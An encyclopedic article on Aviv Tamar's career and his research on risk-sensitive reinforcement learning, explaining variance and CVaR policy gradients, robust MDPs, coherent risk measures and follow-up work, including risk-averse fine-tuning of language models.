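# Aviv Tamar's research on risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning

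## Aviv Tamar's career and the problem of risk in reinforcement learning

Aviv Tamar is a machine-learning researcher who has spent most of his career at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. His main field is reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or manages a share portfolio, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual aim is to maximize the average reward. Between 2012 and 2017, Tamar and various co-authors worked on agents that must also avoid bad runs. Their papers up to early 2015 dealt mostly with limiting the variance of an agent's results and improving its worst outcomes. Work from 2014 and 2015 also covered more general measures of risk and agents whose model of the world is wrong. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method from 2017, keeps a separately specified safety cost under a limit.

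### Career

Tamar took his master's degree at the Technion under Ron Meir. His earliest paper in the bibliographic database dblp, written with Meir and Dotan Di Castro in 2011, concerns agents that already know part of how their environment works. He also did his doctorate at the Technion, under Shie Mannor. According to Mannor's list of former students, the doctorate ran from December 2011 to August 2015 and was titled "Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning". Tamar then held a postdoctoral position with Pieter Abbeel at UC Berkeley before returning to the Technion as a faculty member.

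After his doctorate, Tamar's interests moved towards planning and robots. His list of *Publications* includes a 2016 paper on neural networks with a built-in planning module, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It also includes later work on robots that assemble parts, handle rope and learn how soft objects feel. He still worked on risk, and the list includes papers he co-wrote on risk-sensitive safety analysis (2019) and on safety assurance for systems with learned components (2020). He also wrote a textbook with Mannor and Yishay Mansour, *Reinforcement Learning: Foundations*, which Cambridge University Press (2026) scheduled for the end of July 2026.

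His present post is unclear. In June 2026 the Technion's AI and robotics seminar page listed him as an associate professor and one of the organisers. In August the Technion's research portal also listed him as an associate professor, but with the words "Former affiliation" beneath the title and activity from 2011 to 2026. Neither page lists a new employer.

### Public remarks on safety

Tamar has said little in public about safety outside his technical papers, and what he has said concerns robots. On his homepage, he says his long-term goal is to bring robots into places built around people, such as homes and hospitals. One open problem he names there is how a robot can learn behaviour "in an interpretable and safe manner".

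He went into more detail in a talk on 13 December 2019, at the NeurIPS workshop *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making*. Three of the five listed organisers (Mannor, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow) had written papers on risk with him. In the abstract of *Visual Plan Imagination*, Tamar criticises both of the standard ways to control a robot. Planning methods need engineers to translate what the robot sees into a formal problem by hand, while reinforcement learning can work from raw images but needs a great deal of data and is a "black box". He instead trains a model on images of a system, such as a rope on a table, to generate a sequence of pictures leading from the present state to the goal. A person looks at the pictures before the robot moves and can stop it. Tamar reports in the abstract that the method worked on a real robot handling rope.

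This method relies on a person to check the imagined sequence of pictures for safety, whereas Tamar's doctoral work builds protection into the quantity that the agent maximises. If the robot's movements depart from the pictures, the person has approved something other than what the robot does. In the abstract, Tamar also describes novelty detection, the recognition of inputs unlike the training data, as an important component of the method and of safe decision-making in general.

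In the opinion piece *Towards Deployable RL*, Tamar and his former supervisor argue that "the hype over RL practice and theory is largely unjustified by the facts" (Mannor and Tamar, 2023). They say researchers tune algorithms to a few artificial benchmarks and neglect stability, testing and debugging, which determine whether a company can use a system. They also write that "failure cases are almost never reported" in published experiments. They want groups of researchers to set shared problems that are worth solving in themselves, and they want papers to state the limitations of new algorithms and count negative results as progress. The essay dates from January 2023, before AI companies made reinforcement learning a main method for training language models to reason, so its assessment of the field's practical value is dated, but its complaint about unreported failures does not depend on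 that assessment.

The homepage, the talk's abstract and the essay contain nothing on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI governance, and Tamar's views on both remain unknown.

### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

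The agent's policy, π_θ(a | s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers that fix these probabilities, such as the weights of a neural network. A single run yields a chain of states, actions and rewards, and the total reward is the return, R. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Since both the policy and the environment involve chance, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The standard objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E[R].

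Policy gradient methods improve J by estimating how it changes with θ and then moving θ a small step uphill. Write τ for a whole run and P_θ(τ) for its probability. Then J(θ) is the sum over all possible runs of P_θ(τ)R(τ), and its gradient is the sum of ∇P_θ(τ)R(τ). The agent cannot add up every possible run, but it can sample some. Because ∇P equals P∇log P, the gradient is itself an average over runs:

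∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]

There seems to be an obstacle here, since P_θ(τ) contains the transition probabilities and the agent may not know them. But the logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a run into a sum, and the transition terms in that sum do not contain θ. They drop out on differentiation, which leaves only the policy's own choices:

∇log P_θ(τ) = Σₖ ∇log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ)

The term ∇log π_θ(a | s), called the score, is the direction in which θ must move to make action a more likely in state s. The agent does some runs, adds up the scores along each one, multiplies each total by that run's return, and averages the results. Actions that occur in high-return runs become more likely. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, call this the likelihood ratio method and note that it underlies all policy gradient algorithms.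 Tamar's algorithms for variance and for bad outcomes also use the score, but multiply it by a different number.

The 2012 paper assumes finitely many states and actions. Mannor and Tamar later criticized this kind of theory, writing that no real system has small finite state and action spaces. The score does not require this assumption, which is one reason policy gradients carried over to neural networks and robots.

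### What the average leaves out

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its goal by two routes. The longer route earns a return of 8 or 12, equally often, depending on traffic. The shortcut passes a staircase. It earns 12 in 95 runs out of 100, but in the other 5 the robot falls and the damage lowers the return to −28.

| | Long way | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 4 | 76 |
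| Value at risk, α = 0.05 | 8 | −28 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.10 | 8 | 12 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.10 | 8 | −8 |

An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either route. Let p be the probability that its policy takes the shortcut, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The score is 1 − p for the shortcut and −p for the long way, so the gradient is p(1 − p)(10 − 10) = 0. If an ordinary run on the shortcut earned 12.1 instead of 12, the gradient would push p towards 1, and the robot would eventually fall down the stairs on one in every twenty trips. Sampling can also hide the danger from the agent, since about 36% of batches of twenty shortcut runs include no falls.

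A risk measure reduces the whole distribution of returns to one number. The oldest is the variance, E[(R − J)²], which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the shortcut, it is 0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 38² = 76. Variance is easy to understand, but it counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it. A third route that earned 8 in 95 of 100 runs and 48 in the other 5 would also have a mean of 10 and a variance of 76, even though its worst result would be no worse than that of the long way round.

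Value at risk (VaR) measures only the bad end of the range of returns. At level α it is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value v for which at least a fraction α of runs return v or less. In the table, the shortcut scores −28 with α at 0.05, but with α at 0.10 it scores 12 and looks better than the long way, because falls make up only half of the worst tenth of runs. VaR also doesn't depend on how bad the runs below the quantile are. If a fall returned −1,000 instead of −28, the VaR at α = 0.10 would still be 12.

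Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. For the shortcut, half of the worst tenth of runs are falls and half are ordinary runs, so CVaR is (−28 + 12)/2 = −8. If a fall returned −1,000 instead, CVaR would be −494. CVaR therefore depends on both how often disasters happen and how severe they are, although the user still has to choose α. Some papers count costs instead of rewards, so the worst runs have the highest totals and the signs flip.

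### Two sources of uncertainty

The figures above are all based on a fall rate of exactly 5% on the shortcut. The 2012 paper separates two reasons why an agent may not know what return it will get. Inherent uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Even someone who knows that the rate is 5% cannot tell whether the robot will fall on its next trip. Parametric uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment's parameters exactly. The true rate might be 15%, in which case the shortcut's expected return is 6 and the long way is clearly better.

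More data reduces parametric uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty, and the two call for different remedies. For parametric uncertainty, Tamar and colleagues point to Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each possible value of the parameters, and to robust MDPs, which judge a policy by how it performs under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Their paper concentrates on inherent uncertainty and relies on learning to reduce the parametric kind. They observe that an investor faces both, knowing neither the model that governs the market nor what the market will do tomorrow.

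Researchers had long studied inherent risk in planning, where the transition probabilities are known. In 1972 Howard and Matheson proposed an exponential utility, which makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. In one common form, the agent maximises −(1/β) log E[e^(−βR)], where β sets its aversion to risk. Another approach, the percentile criterion, requires the average reward to exceed some value with a given probability. Much less work had been done on inherent risk in reinforcement learning. Tamar and colleagues single out Borkar and Meyn's work on exponential utilities (2002) and that of Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), who marked certain states as errors, some of them catastrophic, for the agent to avoid.

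They object that people have no intuition for the coefficient in the exponential approach, and the warehouse robot example supports this. The shortcut is worth about as much as a guaranteed return of 9.6 when β is 0.01, but only about −1 when β is 0.1, and the designer has no basis in the task for choosing between the two values. They argue that people do seem to understand variance, and that investors already rely on it through the Sharpe ratio, which divides expected profit by its standard deviation. They therefore chose variance, although they knew that it makes the optimisation problem much harder.

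## 2012 to early 2015: learning to limit variance and bad outcomes

### Why variance is hard to optimise

A planner who knows the transition probabilities usually solves an MDP by dynamic programming, which starts from the last step and works backwards, picking the best action in each state. This works for the expected return because the best action in a state does not depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. It does depend on that when the goal involves variance, because an agent can narrow the spread of its final returns by earning less after a lucky start and more after an unlucky one.

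Sobel recognised the difficulty in 1982. Mannor and Tsitsiklis later proved, in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), that maximising the mean return under a limit on variance is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

Tamar and colleagues give a small example in their 2012 paper. An agent takes two steps, and on each it chooses between a reward of +1 and a reward of −1. Fixed choices give a total of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. No single run can return 1, so the agent has to randomise to average 1. The least variable way is to take +1 on one step and toss a fair coin on the other, so that half the runs return 0, half return 2, and the variance is 1. If the variance limit is 0.5, a learner that starts with a mean of 0 and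 changes its policy in small steps cannot reach a mean of 2 without breaking the limit near a mean of 1, even though the final policy has no variance.

### The 2012 variance gradient

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor therefore settled for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Their starting point is a recursion. Let J(x) be the expected reward still to come from state x and V(x) its variance, in a task that ends on reaching a state x*. Then

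V(x) = ρ(x) + Σ_{y≠x*} P(y | x) V(y)

where P(y | x) is the transition probability under the current policy and ρ(x) is the variance of J(y) over the possible next states y, with J counted as 0 at the end. The uncertainty from x is the uncertainty about where the agent goes next plus the average uncertainty from there. For a small, known model these are linear equations, which a computer can solve and differentiate exactly.

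Without a model, the agent has to estimate the gradient from runs. Since V = E[R²] − J², the likelihood ratio method gives

∇V = E[R² z] − 2J∇J

where z = ∇log P_θ(τ) is the sum of the scores along a run. One run gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. The second is a product of two averages, and here a single run fails. It offers R as an estimate of J and Rz as an estimate of ∇J, but both depend on the same luck, so their product averages to E[R²z]. Putting that into the formula leaves R²z − 2R²z = −R²z, which has the wrong sign on the first term and no correction for the mean.

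The agent could use separate batches of runs for J and ∇J. Tamar and colleagues instead keep running estimates J̃ and Ṽ and update them after every run with step size a:

J̃ ← J̃ + a(R − J̃)

Ṽ ← Ṽ + a(R² − J̃² − Ṽ)

To hold the variance below a limit b, they maximise J − λ max(0, V − b)², where λ sets the size of the penalty. The gradient of this objective is ∇J − 2λ max(0, V − b)∇V. Replacing ∇J by Rz and ∇V by (R² − 2J̃R)z gives the policy update, with its own step size c:

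θ ← θ + c [R − 2λ max(0, Ṽ − b)(R² − 2J̃R)] z

While the estimated variance is under the limit, the penalty is zero and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step. Both step sizes shrink over time, but c shrinks faster, so c/a tends to zero. The policy then changes slowly enough for J̃ and Ṽ to track J and V, and the update behaves as if the agent knew J and V.

Under smoothness conditions, the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective. That optimum can lie slightly above the variance limit, because the penalty for a small excess is close to zero. The paper's method is to solve the problem, raise λ, and start again from the solution. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, proved one for mean-variance objectives, with an error bound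 proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of updates. Their algorithm estimates the gradient differently, by comparing slightly altered policies.

The 2012 experiment uses a simple investment problem. An investor holds a safe asset, which pays a fixed interest rate and can be cashed at any time. At each step the investor may move a fixed fraction of the money into a risky asset, whose interest rate switches at random between high and low. The risky asset can't be cashed until it matures, and it sometimes defaults. The policy trained on average reward took large risks and earned more than the one trained with a variance limit of 20. A third policy, trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio, almost never bought the risky asset.

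The third result is probably due to the ratio itself. It divides the gain by the standard deviation, so a gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10, while a gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 5. Tamar and colleagues did not explain the behaviour, but suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

### Estimating variance from every state

The 2012 algorithm estimates a single variance, that of the total reward over a whole run. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) estimated the variance of the future reward from every state under a fixed policy, in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*. They extended temporal-difference learning, which moves a state's estimate towards the reward received there plus the next state's estimate.

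Their method learns the expected future reward J(x) and its second moment M(x), the average of its square. Squaring "reward now plus reward later" and taking averages gives the second of these equations:

J(x) = r(x) + Σ P(y | x) J(y)

M(x) = r(x)² + 2r(x) Σ P(y | x) J(y) + Σ P(y | x) M(y)

The variance is then M − J². The two equations are linear in J and M together, so much of the existing theory still applies. In large problems, the method approximates J and M as weighted sums of features of the state. The combined update is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most β times its previous value, where β < 1, so it has exactly one solution. Tamar and his coauthors prove that an online version and a least-squares version both converge to that solution with probability 1. The solution's error is at most 1/(1 − β) times the error of projecting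 the true J and M onto the features.

This bound covers J and M but does not stop the estimate of M from falling below J², which would make the estimated variance negative. In a chain of 30 states, this happened at the last two states. To prevent it, Tamar and his coauthors add the constraint M ≥ J² at chosen states to the least-squares problem.

They tested the method on a simulated ball that has to get through a maze of sharp obstacles. The method used 3,000 runs to map the standard deviation of the time to the target across the maze. A direct estimate, with 500 runs from each of 2,500 points, took 1,250,000 runs. The map showed that an area before the first turn was riskier than the point farthest from the target. The expected time alone did not show this.

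The authors said it was still unclear how to use the variance function to improve a policy. Later in 2013, Tamar and Mannor used the function in an actor-critic algorithm, a policy gradient method that relies on learned value estimates. In *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) learned the variance directly from the squared errors of the value estimates instead of using the second moment. In a grid world with a patch of random rewards, their algorithm had clearly lower variance than Tamar and Mannor's and a similar mean return. It also reduced the variance on simulated walking robots, with a slightly lower mean return.

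### Sensitivity to the size of rewards

In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out another weakness of methods that estimate E[R²]. The gradient contains R², so its estimate depends heavily on the size of the returns. They built a maze in which the shorter route crosses a square whose reward is randomly −15, −1 or 13, while the rewards on the longer route are fixed. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 leaves the longer route's variance at zero, so it should not make a risk-averse agent less cautious. Yet the 2012 method and two other variance methods did worse after the change. In a simulated spacecraft landing, where success earns 100 points, the 2012 method learned no reasonable policy.

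Luo and colleagues add that shrinking all the rewards does not solve the problem. Multiplying the rewards by a factor c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², which can change the best policy. If the objective is J − λV, dividing λ by c restores the original trade-off. The whole gradient is then scaled by c, so its estimate is as noisy relative to its size as before.

They instead propose Gini deviation, half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. (Variance is half the average squared difference.) Gini deviation grows in proportion to c. Their algorithm learned cautious policies in tasks where the variance methods failed, but it needs a batch of runs for each update, whereas the 2012 method updates after every run.

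Gini deviation also gives much less weight to rare disasters than variance does. For the warehouse robot, the shortcut's variance is 19 times the long way's (76 against 4), but its Gini deviation is only 1.9 times as large (1.9 against 1). Like variance, Gini deviation counts unusually good runs as risk.

### The CVaR gradient

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) derived a gradient of CVaR for problems where the decision affects the probabilities of different outcomes. Reinforcement learning is such a problem, since an agent's policy changes which states it visits. Earlier methods for optimising CVaR mostly assumed that the decision leaves these probabilities unchanged, as when a small investor buys shares without moving their price.

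Let f(z) be the probability density of the return and ν its VaR at level α. The CVaR is the integral of z f(z) over all returns up to ν, divided by α. A change in θ alters f, and it also moves ν. But the probability of a return below ν must stay equal to α, so its derivative is zero:

∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(ν)∇ν = 0

where the integral again runs up to ν. Differentiating the CVaR gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) [∫ z ∇f(z) dz + ν f(ν)∇ν]

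The first equation allows −∫∇f(z) dz to replace f(ν)∇ν, which leaves (1/α)∫(z − ν)∇f(z) dz. For an agent's runs, the same argument leads to

∇CVaR = E[(R − ν) z_τ | R ≤ ν]

where z_τ is the sum of the scores along the run.

When the policy gradient is computed from only the worst runs, ν must be subtracted from their returns. In the ordinary gradient, subtracting a constant from the return makes no difference on average, because the scores average to zero over all runs, but they generally don't over the worst runs alone. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed return with mean θ and variance 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages 1 − √(2/π)θ, which is negative once θ exceeds about 1.25. (The paper's appendix mistakenly has a plus sign here.) When θ is large, even the worst returns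 are mostly positive, so without the subtraction the method encourages the actions that led to them.

To estimate the gradient, the agent does N runs, sorts them from lowest to highest return, and takes the return in position αN (rounded up) as the VaR. Each run at or below that value gets the weight (R − VaR)/(αN), and every other run gets zero. Suppose the agent does 20 runs with α = 0.2, and the four lowest returns are −10, −7, −5 and −4. Then αN is 4, so the estimated VaR is the fourth-lowest return, −4.

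| Return | Return minus VaR | Weight on the run's scores |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | −1.5 |
| −7 | −3 | −0.75 |
| −5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 better runs | not used | 0 |

Only three of the twenty runs affect the policy, and all three have negative weights. The update makes the actions in those runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's return falls below the VaR.

The estimate is biased because the VaR is itself estimated from a sample, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum if the number of runs per update keeps growing, even very slowly. The proof assumes that returns vary continuously. For discrete returns, they suggest adding a tiny amount of noise, and they call the issue "of little importance in practice".

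They tested the method on the video game Tetris. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could wait for a big clearance at the risk of filling the board. They trained one policy with the CVaR method and another with a standard policy gradient, starting both from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR method used α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. Over 10,000 evaluation games, the CVaR policy had a lower average score but fewer very bad games. It had learned to avoid deep gaps between columns, which can score well when filled but raise the height of the board. They did not try to match the best Tetris programs of the time, which used a different kind of algorithm.

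Small values of α make the estimate very noisy. With α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, only the two worst games fall in the tail, and the second has a weight of zero because it sets the VaR. Tamar and his coauthors therefore tried importance sampling. The agent trains in a simulator modified to reduce this noise, and the algorithm multiplies each game's weight by the ratio of its original probability to its modified one. Importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence, but it requires a simulator that the researcher can alter.

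### Wasted runs and ignored successes

Seven years later, Mannor helped to show that the method has a more serious problem than noise. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues note that CVaR methods discard a fraction 1 − α of their data, including all the best runs. They call the loss of the best runs "blindness to success".

In their test maze, an agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. In 20% of episodes, a guard watches the short route and deducts an average of 32 points. The long route has the better CVaR. During training with the 2015 method at α = 0.05, the agent took the long route in as many as half the episodes of a batch, but none of those were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent wandered until time ran out in all the worst episodes and scored exactly −32. The VaR was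 then also −32, so every weight was zero and learning stopped.

The 2015 paper set aside this case of discrete returns, and tiny noise would add only tiny weights. Larger batches do not help either. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β > α of runs share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most n·e^(−2N(β−α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this bound is below one in ten million even over a million updates.

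Their remedy has two parts. Training starts with α at 1 and gradually lowers it to the target, so that the agent sees successful runs early. A sampler also learns which conditions are dangerous, such as a guard who imposes a large penalty, and generates more of them. In the maze, neither part was enough alone. The agent learned the short route with only the gradual α, and it still overlooked successful runs with only the sampler. With both, it learned the long route. In a driving game at α = 0.01, the combination cut the CVaR of the cost by 28%, while the 2015 method did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR.

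The sampler requires control over the training conditions, and later remedies are meant to work without that control. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. In the example with 20 runs, a cap of −4 makes the average capped return −4.5. A policy gradient that subtracts this average would give each of the 17 runs at or above the cap a positive weight, so the agent also learns from runs that went well. Maximising the capped average is equivalent to maximising CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy, but that value is unknown in advance.

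*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a VaR term to the CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels below α, and VaR, unlike CVaR, has a form of dynamic programming that uses all the data. In the paper's tests, this method learned much faster than the plain CVaR gradient and did better than the other remedies, including return capping.

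Vijayan and Prashanth object to CVaR itself because it gives equal weight to all returns below the VaR and none to those above it, which none of this work addresses. They prefer measures that weight the whole distribution, with more weight on worse outcomes.

### Current uses

Researchers still work on both objectives. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that the mean-variance problem for total reward over a fixed number of steps still lacked an efficient method, and lists portfolio selection and inventory management as applications.

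Researchers also use CVaR to train language models. *RiskPO* (2025) applies risk-based objectives to training on tasks with checkable answers, and cites the 2015 gradient as a predecessor. Other work aims at safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the language model's responses, and training raises the average score. Liu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) that many safe responses can then offset a rare, severely harmful one. A 2024 method, Risk-Averse RLHF, instead ranks sampled responses and trains on the lowest-scoring ones, much as the 2015 algorithm does with runs. Its α is fixed during training, although a medical adviser may need more caution than a creative-writing assistant.

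Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so the operator can choose the level of caution when using it. A second network learns the VaR for each prompt and α. This threshold falls when more than a fraction α of responses score below it and rises when fewer do. As with return capping, responses above the threshold stay in the calculation but all count the same.

The single model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each α. Feeding α into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with 2.8 and 8 billion. The "worst" responses here are those with the lowest reward, so the method does not protect against harmful responses that get high scores from the reward model.

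## 2014 and 2015: general risk measures and protection against a wrong model

The variance and CVaR gradients protect an agent against bad luck, but they rely on training runs from the environment in which it will later work. If the warehouse robot falls less often in a simulator than in reality, even the worst simulated runs are too mild. In 2014 and 2015, Tamar and his co-authors studied the problem of a wrong model and found that it has much in common with risk.

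### Worst-case planning in large problems

A robust MDP, which judges a policy by the worst transition probabilities in a given set, can take that set from a statistical confidence interval. If the candidate probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for another, dynamic programming still works, with one extra step:

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

For each action, the planner finds the candidate probabilities that give the worst expected outcome. It then picks the action whose worst case is best.

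This calculation needs a value for every state and a separate minimisation for every state and action. A task described by ten variables, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) therefore use approximation in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*. In an earlier preprint, *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) write V(s) as a weighted sum of a few features of the state, so the planner has to find only the weights.

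In the preprint's algorithm, the agent follows a fixed policy through a long simulated run. At each state, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted worst-case average of its current estimates for the next state. It refits the weights to these sums and repeats both steps until the weights settle. Then it changes the policy to favour the actions with the highest robust values, and starts again. The run can miss most states because the weights also give values to states the agent has not visited.

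The weights do not always settle. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed policy if some β below 1 satisfies

γP(s′ | s, a) ≤ βP̂(s′ | s, a)

for every candidate P, where P̂ is the transition probability in the simulated run. The update is then a contraction, with an error bound like that of the 2013 variance method. The condition is demanding when γ is close to 1. Suppose the data put the chance of a price rise at 0.5, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.55. Then γ must be below 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The preprint includes an example in which a single state that breaks the condition makes the estimates diverge.

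Transitions that end the task are exempt, so the method suits problems in which the only decision is when to stop. In these problems, data from a policy that never stops can be used for every other policy.

The experiment was a problem of this kind, involving an American put option, which lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. The asset's simulated price rose or fell by a fixed factor at each step, and Tamar and colleagues estimated the chance of a rise from a limited number of price histories. One policy relied on this estimate alone, while the robust policy assumed the least favourable value in the estimate's confidence interval. Protection against a wrong model made the robust policy risk-averse. Over 200 repetitions under the true probability, it earned more than the other policy in the bad runs and less in the good ones, and the difference grew with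 the uncertainty.

*Scaling Up Robust MDPs* covers only approximations that are weighted sums of features. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) also gives robust algorithms for smooth nonlinear approximations.

### Coherent risk measures

Until 2015, each risk measure needed its own gradient. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derived one formula for a whole class of measures that is standard in finance. The paper counts costs, so high totals are bad. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

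- Convexity: a mixture of two investments is no riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks.
- Monotonicity: if one investment costs at least as much as another whatever happens, it is at least as risky.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling an investment doubles its risk.

CVaR satisfies all four, but VaR fails on convexity. For example, suppose two independent bonds each default with probability 4%. At α = 0.05, the VaR of either bond alone shows no loss. Splitting the money equally between them gives a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so the VaR shows a loss even though the investor has diversified.

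The gradient depends on a theorem about these measures. A risk measure ρ is coherent if and only if it is a worst-case expectation,

ρ(Z) = max_ξ Σ P(ω)ξ(ω)Z(ω)

where Z(ω) is the cost of outcome ω, and the weights ξ range over a fixed convex set that defines the measure. The weights are never negative, and the new probabilities Pξ must add up to 1. For CVaR, the set contains all such weights up to 1/α. With α = 0.1, an adversary can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 10. On the robot's shortcut, the adversary raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 50%, and the expected return becomes −8, the CVaR from the earlier table.

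Changing the policy parameters θ changes P, and it also changes the worst weights ξ*. The second effect drops out of the gradient, because ξ* is already at a maximum and small shifts in it make no difference to first order. What remains is

∇ρ = E_ξ*[(Z − λ)∇log P] − (terms for any limits on ξ that depend on P)

The expectation uses the worst-case probabilities. The Lagrange multiplier λ comes from the requirement that these probabilities add up to 1, and it is the rate at which ρ would rise if their sum could be slightly larger. For CVaR, λ is the VaR and the extra terms vanish, so the formula reduces to the CVaR gradient. For a measure without a known solution, the algorithm samples N runs, solves a convex optimisation problem with one weight per run, and puts the resulting weights and multipliers into the formula. The estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows.

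The new proof also covers discrete returns, but learning can still stall when all the worst runs tie.

### Three assets

Tamar and colleagues illustrated the choice of risk measure with an agent that buys one of three assets. Assets A1 and A2 have normally distributed returns. A3's returns follow a Pareto distribution. They are never below 1 but are occasionally enormous, which makes their variance infinite. The agent learned from 10,000 samples per update.

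They trained three policies. The first used an ordinary policy gradient, the second maximised the mean minus the semideviation, and the third maximised the mean minus the standard deviation, using Tamar's 2012 method. Semideviation is like standard deviation but counts only results worse than the mean, and the resulting risk measure is coherent.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 4 | 3 |
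| Standard deviation | 1 | 6 | infinite |
| Mean minus semideviation | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.64 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 | −2 | −∞ |

The paper gives A2 as N(4, 6) without specifying whether 6 is the variance or the standard deviation. The published result fits only a standard deviation of 6, because with a variance of 6, A2 would have won on both risk-averse objectives.

The semideviation policy chose A3 and the standard-deviation policy chose A1. The choice of A1 is hard to defend, because A3 is at least as likely as A1 to pay more than any given amount (in economics, A3 "stochastically dominates" A1). The standard-deviation policy rejected A3 because of its very high returns. The example is extreme, since no real asset has a known infinite variance.

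### Risk at the start and risk at every step

So far, ρ has been applied once, to the total cost of a run. Such a measure is static, and it can make an agent abandon its own plan. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1. The agent's first step gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

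The gamble is the better plan when judged from the start. The worst tenth of runs are those that reach the fork, and they average 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it. But if the agent reaches the fork and applies the same α again, the worst tenth of the gamble's results is −2, so the agent prefers the 0.

A dynamic risk measure avoids the conflict by applying ρ at every step to the risk-adjusted value of the next step. In the example, the agent takes the 0 at the fork, and its initial plan already accounts for that choice. But applying the measure repeatedly can make the agent extremely cautious. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's problem, it accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5. Lamarre and Kelly (2025) add in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* that it is unclear how risk-averse a chain of CVaRs is.

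Tamar and colleagues also derived a gradient for dynamic risk measures. Because the risk at each step is a worst-case expectation, the value function is that of a robust MDP. They estimated this value function with a modified version of the 2014 method. To estimate the gradient, the agent has to sample transitions from the worst-case probabilities, which usually requires a simulator.

In *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement by reweighting ordinary data. They also proved that the gradient can lead to a poor policy. In their example, one slot machine costs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while another always costs 0.5. The fixed cost is better both on average and in the worst case, yet an agent can get stuck on the risky machine, which does not happen with ordinary expected return.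 At α = 0.1, once the agent picks the risky machine more than one time in eight, the worst tenth of outcomes all cost 1 and the gradient vanishes.

### CVaR as protection against an adversary

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues connected static CVaR to errors in the model. Suppose an adversary can multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/α. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at level α.

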